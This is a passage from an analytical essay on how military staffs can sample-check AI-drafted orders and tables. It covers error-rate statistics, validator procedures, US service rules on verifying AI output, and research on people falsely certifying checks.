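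If 10 percent of a draft's lines were wrong, 30 randomly chosen lines would all be correct only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). A staff that checks 30 random lines and finds no errors can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 10 percent. For other sample sizes with no errors, the 95 percent upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of lines checked.

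| Checks in a row with no error | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Thirty checks without an error do not rule out an error rate of 5 percent, because at that rate a staff would get the same result about one time in five. If one of the 30 checks finds an error, the plausible maximum error rate rises to about 15 percent.

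Checking five lines from each order takes ten minutes at two minutes a line. A brigade doing this would have 30 checks after six orders and 300 after sixty. The Louisiana brigade had three orders in its rotation, so it would have had 15 checks, and an error rate of 18 percent would still be possible even if all 15 lines were correct. If twenty brigades used the same model for the same kind of product and shared one log, they would have 300 checks after three orders each.

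Lines from the same order are also less informative than lines from different orders, because one bad source can cause errors in several of them. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between lines in the same draft, 30 lines drawn five at a time from six orders give about as much information as 17 independent lines, and the plausible maximum rises from 10 percent to about 16 percent.

Whether the sample is worth its time depends on how many drafts are still to come. Suppose a staff will use a new tool for 20 movement tables before the next update. The staff thinks there is a four in five chance that 2 percent of the tables are wrong and a one in five chance that 40 percent are, perhaps because the tool handles this brigade's report format badly. With a loss of 8 per bad table, the average error rate of just under 10 percent is below break-even, so a staff following the rule for a single draft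 would skip every check.

The staff checks the first three tables anyway, and checks all the rest if it finds an error. By themselves, those three checks lose about 1.2 battalion-hours more than they save. If the tool is bad, the staff has a 74 percent chance of discovering it, and then saves about 1.5 battalion-hours on each of the other 17 tables. If the tool is good, a single error could still make the staff check 17 tables for little benefit, but the chance of this is small. Overall, the three checks gain about 2 battalion-hours. With only five tables to come, they would lose time.

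Sampling is slow to detect when a tool gets worse without warning. If 12 percent of tables become wrong, a staff that checks one table in ten, and catches nine in ten of the errors in those it checks, will issue about 93 tables on average before it finds a bad one. Under the assumptions used earlier, it would hear of one from its battalions after about 33. The staff should therefore concentrate its checks after any change it knows about. If it checks the first ten tables after a model update, it has about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one error at the same 12 percent error rate.

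A staff can use a random sample to estimate the tool's error rate, but the sample is a poor measure of how well checkers catch errors. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. To find out whether section chiefs catch 90 percent of errors or 30 percent, a staff has to plant errors. It should do so in training, where a missed one harms nobody.

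Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, applies the logic of sampling every day to its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people check the agents' work daily and decide task by task whether an agent may work alone. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the command plans to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable, though a human still reviews everything for now. Jarmak also recommends widening freedom gradually, but only within the class of action where an agent has built its record, so a staff that has found 300 radio frequencies correct would still need to check march times.

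### Limits set before the deadline

Staff officers shouldn't have to decide at three in the morning whether to check a table. The three captains from Louisiana argue in their Modern War Institute article that a brigade should settle such questions in its standing procedures "before operational pressure tests them." They want a named validator for each type of product, a single authoritative copy of every document, and a way of tracking versions. The last two keep a checker from comparing the draft with an out-of-date order.

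The captains would also bar AI from writing the commander's intent, or any product that needs a commander's approval, without explicit human validation. Their brigade did not let AI authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. They judge that a brigade that adopts AI without these controls is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it at all, but they base this on one rotation and had no brigade using AI without the controls for comparison.

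Naming a validator takes almost no time, but it makes one officer the bottleneck. The logistics chief who validates the fuel figures may be asleep when they arrive or needed in the wargame. Each validator therefore needs a named deputy, and the procedure should specify what happens if neither is available. Otherwise the planner will decide, which the limit was meant to prevent. A brigade could also list the kinds of item that are always checked. The tool that Wilcox and Pfaff describe could neither calculate nor handle geography, so march times and grid references are obvious entries until a staff's own log shows that its tool does better.

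A staff can also reserve time for checking within the headquarters' third. Marine planners already compare their order with those of the higher, adjacent and subordinate commanders in an "orders crosswalk", after they reconcile the order's own parts with each other and before the commander signs. The crosswalk catches a wrong boundary or start time that a model copied from an old document, but not a fuel figure that is wrong in every order.

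In a 24-hour planning cycle, a 90-minute block for checking is about 6 percent of the time, and it takes that time from the wargame or other staff work. If the block is at the end of the schedule, every earlier delay will also cut into it, and evidence from the training centers suggests that there will be delays. It helps to split the block, with half an hour before the second warning order to check the instructions that subordinates will act on first, and an hour before the signature. The commander can also refuse to shorten the check in order to get the approval briefing early, which a late staff will probably propose.

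Some items will still go out unchecked. Staffs already keep a list of planning assumptions, things they treat as true so that planning can continue, and they try to confirm or replace each one before the operation. They can add an unchecked figure to that list, as in this invented example.

| Unchecked item | Staff assumes | Who confirms it, and when | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in 2nd Battalion | 60 | Movement officer, 1600 | The next battalion starts later |
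| Fuel on hand | Enough for one day | Logistics officer, 1900 | Units refuel before they move |
| Radio frequencies | Same as last order | Nobody | Units fall back on the last order |

The commander reads the list and either accepts the risk or tells the staff to check something after all. This takes a few minutes and moves the decision from the planner, who saves time by skipping checks, to someone who is also responsible for the battalions. Filling in the last column also makes the staff think about recovery. If nobody can fill it in for an item, that item probably should not go out unchecked.

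Listing unchecked items as assumptions has limits. An ordinary assumption covers something the staff cannot yet know, such as whether a bridge will still be standing on Thursday. The staff could check a vehicle count with a telephone call, so calling an unchecked count an assumption can make neglect look like proper procedure. A list of 60 items is also useless, because the commander will accept them all at a glance. He can consider only about five or six, chosen by how much would be lost if each were wrong. He also cannot accept risks that the law does not leave to him, such as attacking an unverified target.

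The staff may already have part of this record. In the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), the chief information officer tells the owners of AI systems to keep prompts and AI-generated content as official records that others can trace and audit. The instruction covers inputs, outputs, iterations and feedback, but not who checked the result. Adding a field for who checked it, with "not checked" as a permitted answer, would give the staff the log it needs to calculate its error rate. Officers may hesitate to enter "not checked" because the memorandum reminds them that the public can request these records.

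### What American rules require

The American services' rules on AI drafts are short, and most of them tell people to check everything. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) warns that these tools invent convincing data and requires a "robust review process" around them, which may include human expertise. Pharathikoune's *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness*, a February 2025 paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, says a subject matter expert should always review and validate what the Army's chatbots produce. Pharathikoune used AI to help produce the paper, which includes a notice that its content has been reviewed for accuracy.

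The U.S. Marine Corps has the strictest wording. Since January 2026, its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) has required everyone who uses GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, to verify any output before using it for official purposes, and has made the user accountable for the product. Neither this message nor Pharathikoune's paper covers what a staff should do when it has run out of time to check. A Marine staff that released a marked but unchecked AI draft would seem to be breaking the rule as written, even if the commander had accepted the risk and the battalions were better off.

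Requiring a person to approve every draft is realistic in some jobs. The U.S. Army's *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class* reports that an instructor named Ragan told Army public affairs students that nothing should leave a newsroom without someone's personal sign-off. That is practical for a press release, which is a page or two long. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who writes Army manuals with the help of AI, as saying, "I'm paid to check it." The error he sees most often is an invented source, such as a 1994 article by a colonel who never wrote one. A search takes minutes to show whether a source exists, and that delay is acceptable for a manual but not for a battalion that needs to start digging.

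The problem is most serious in targeting. Critics warned at a September 2026 hearing in Washington that AI may move faster than people can authenticate its output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A commander can relax the check on a radio frequency, but relaxing the check on a target would defeat the purpose of checking.

### A signature without a reading

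If a rule requires a check, staff may sign for it without doing it. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), an Army War College study, offers the best evidence for this objection. Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, about requirements that no unit could meet in full. An earlier study they cite counted 297 days of mandatory training for company commanders who had 256 days available. Units could seldom report that they had not done something, so they reported that they had.

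The officers described squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once for each member, and printed nine certificates. Raters and their subordinates signed for quarterly counselling sessions that never took place, and made up dates that did not fall on weekends. Staff officers in the Pentagon knew the figures they received were unreliable. Wong and Gerras think an officer may feel uneasy about the first false signature, but after many false signatures, signing becomes a way of getting through the paperwork.

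One captain faced a choice much like the one between checking a draft and planning. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan had to send up an illustrated slide for every incident. The captain, who had four hours between missions, asked whether 15 minutes was better spent on a slide or on planning the next operation. He began pasting in old slides from similar incidents. He may well have been right about the 15 minutes, but headquarters received false reports instead of no reports. The same thing could happen if officers must certify that they checked a draft. An officer who skipped a check for good reason would log it as done with no errors found, and 30 such entries would seem to prove an error rate below 10 percent when nobody had checked anything.

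Wong and Gerras collected admissions in group discussions and did not measure how common the practice was. Most of their examples are administrative chores that can be neglected without immediate harm, so officers may take more care with an order their own battalions will carry out.

Studies differ on how much people change AI drafts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested shopping chatbots for faults, and an AI drafted their reports. They often accepted the drafts with little change, which may mean that they didn't read them closely or that the drafts were good. Clinicians changed their drafts much more in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the AI draft in 58 percent of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43 percent of those. *A scoping review of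 studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that other pilots also found that nearly all such drafts needed editing before clinicians could send them.

Edits show that somebody read the draft, but many of them may concern tone. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, offers better evidence that checking catches errors. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent, and that omissions are especially hard to notice. But the clinicians had advantages that a staff lacks. They had usually been in the room with the patient, and in simulations they needed about 4.5 minutes to edit a note. At 4.5 minutes a page, a 40-page order would take three hours.

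Telling officers that they are responsible, as the Marine rule does, may not help. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people select job applicants using an AI dashboard. Some first read general information about the system, some read that it could make errors, and some read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to verify more, but the reminder of responsibility, to the researchers' surprise, did not. Verifying more was also correlated with choosing more suitable applicants. A staff that logs random checks can warn officers about errors every morning, with a message such as "Two of the last 40 march times were wrong, both on the northern route."

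The form of the sign-off can also help. A tick doesn't show that anyone checked the item. A checker who has to write down the figure he found, and the report he found it in, must at least open the report, which takes a few extra seconds per item. He could still copy the figure from the draft, or look at it without taking it in, as some of the engineering students did with their readings. Wong and Gerras also recommend fewer requirements and leaders who are satisfied with an honest 85 percent. For a staff, that means asking for signatures only on the items whose errors would do the most harm, and accepting "not checked" on the rest without a reprimand.

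The commander can then sample signatures as he samples drafts. Once a day he picks one signed item at random and asks the officer to show him the source. If half the items were signed without a check, he has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of them in five days. If one in five was, the chance is 67 percent, and he needs about two weeks to be equally sure.
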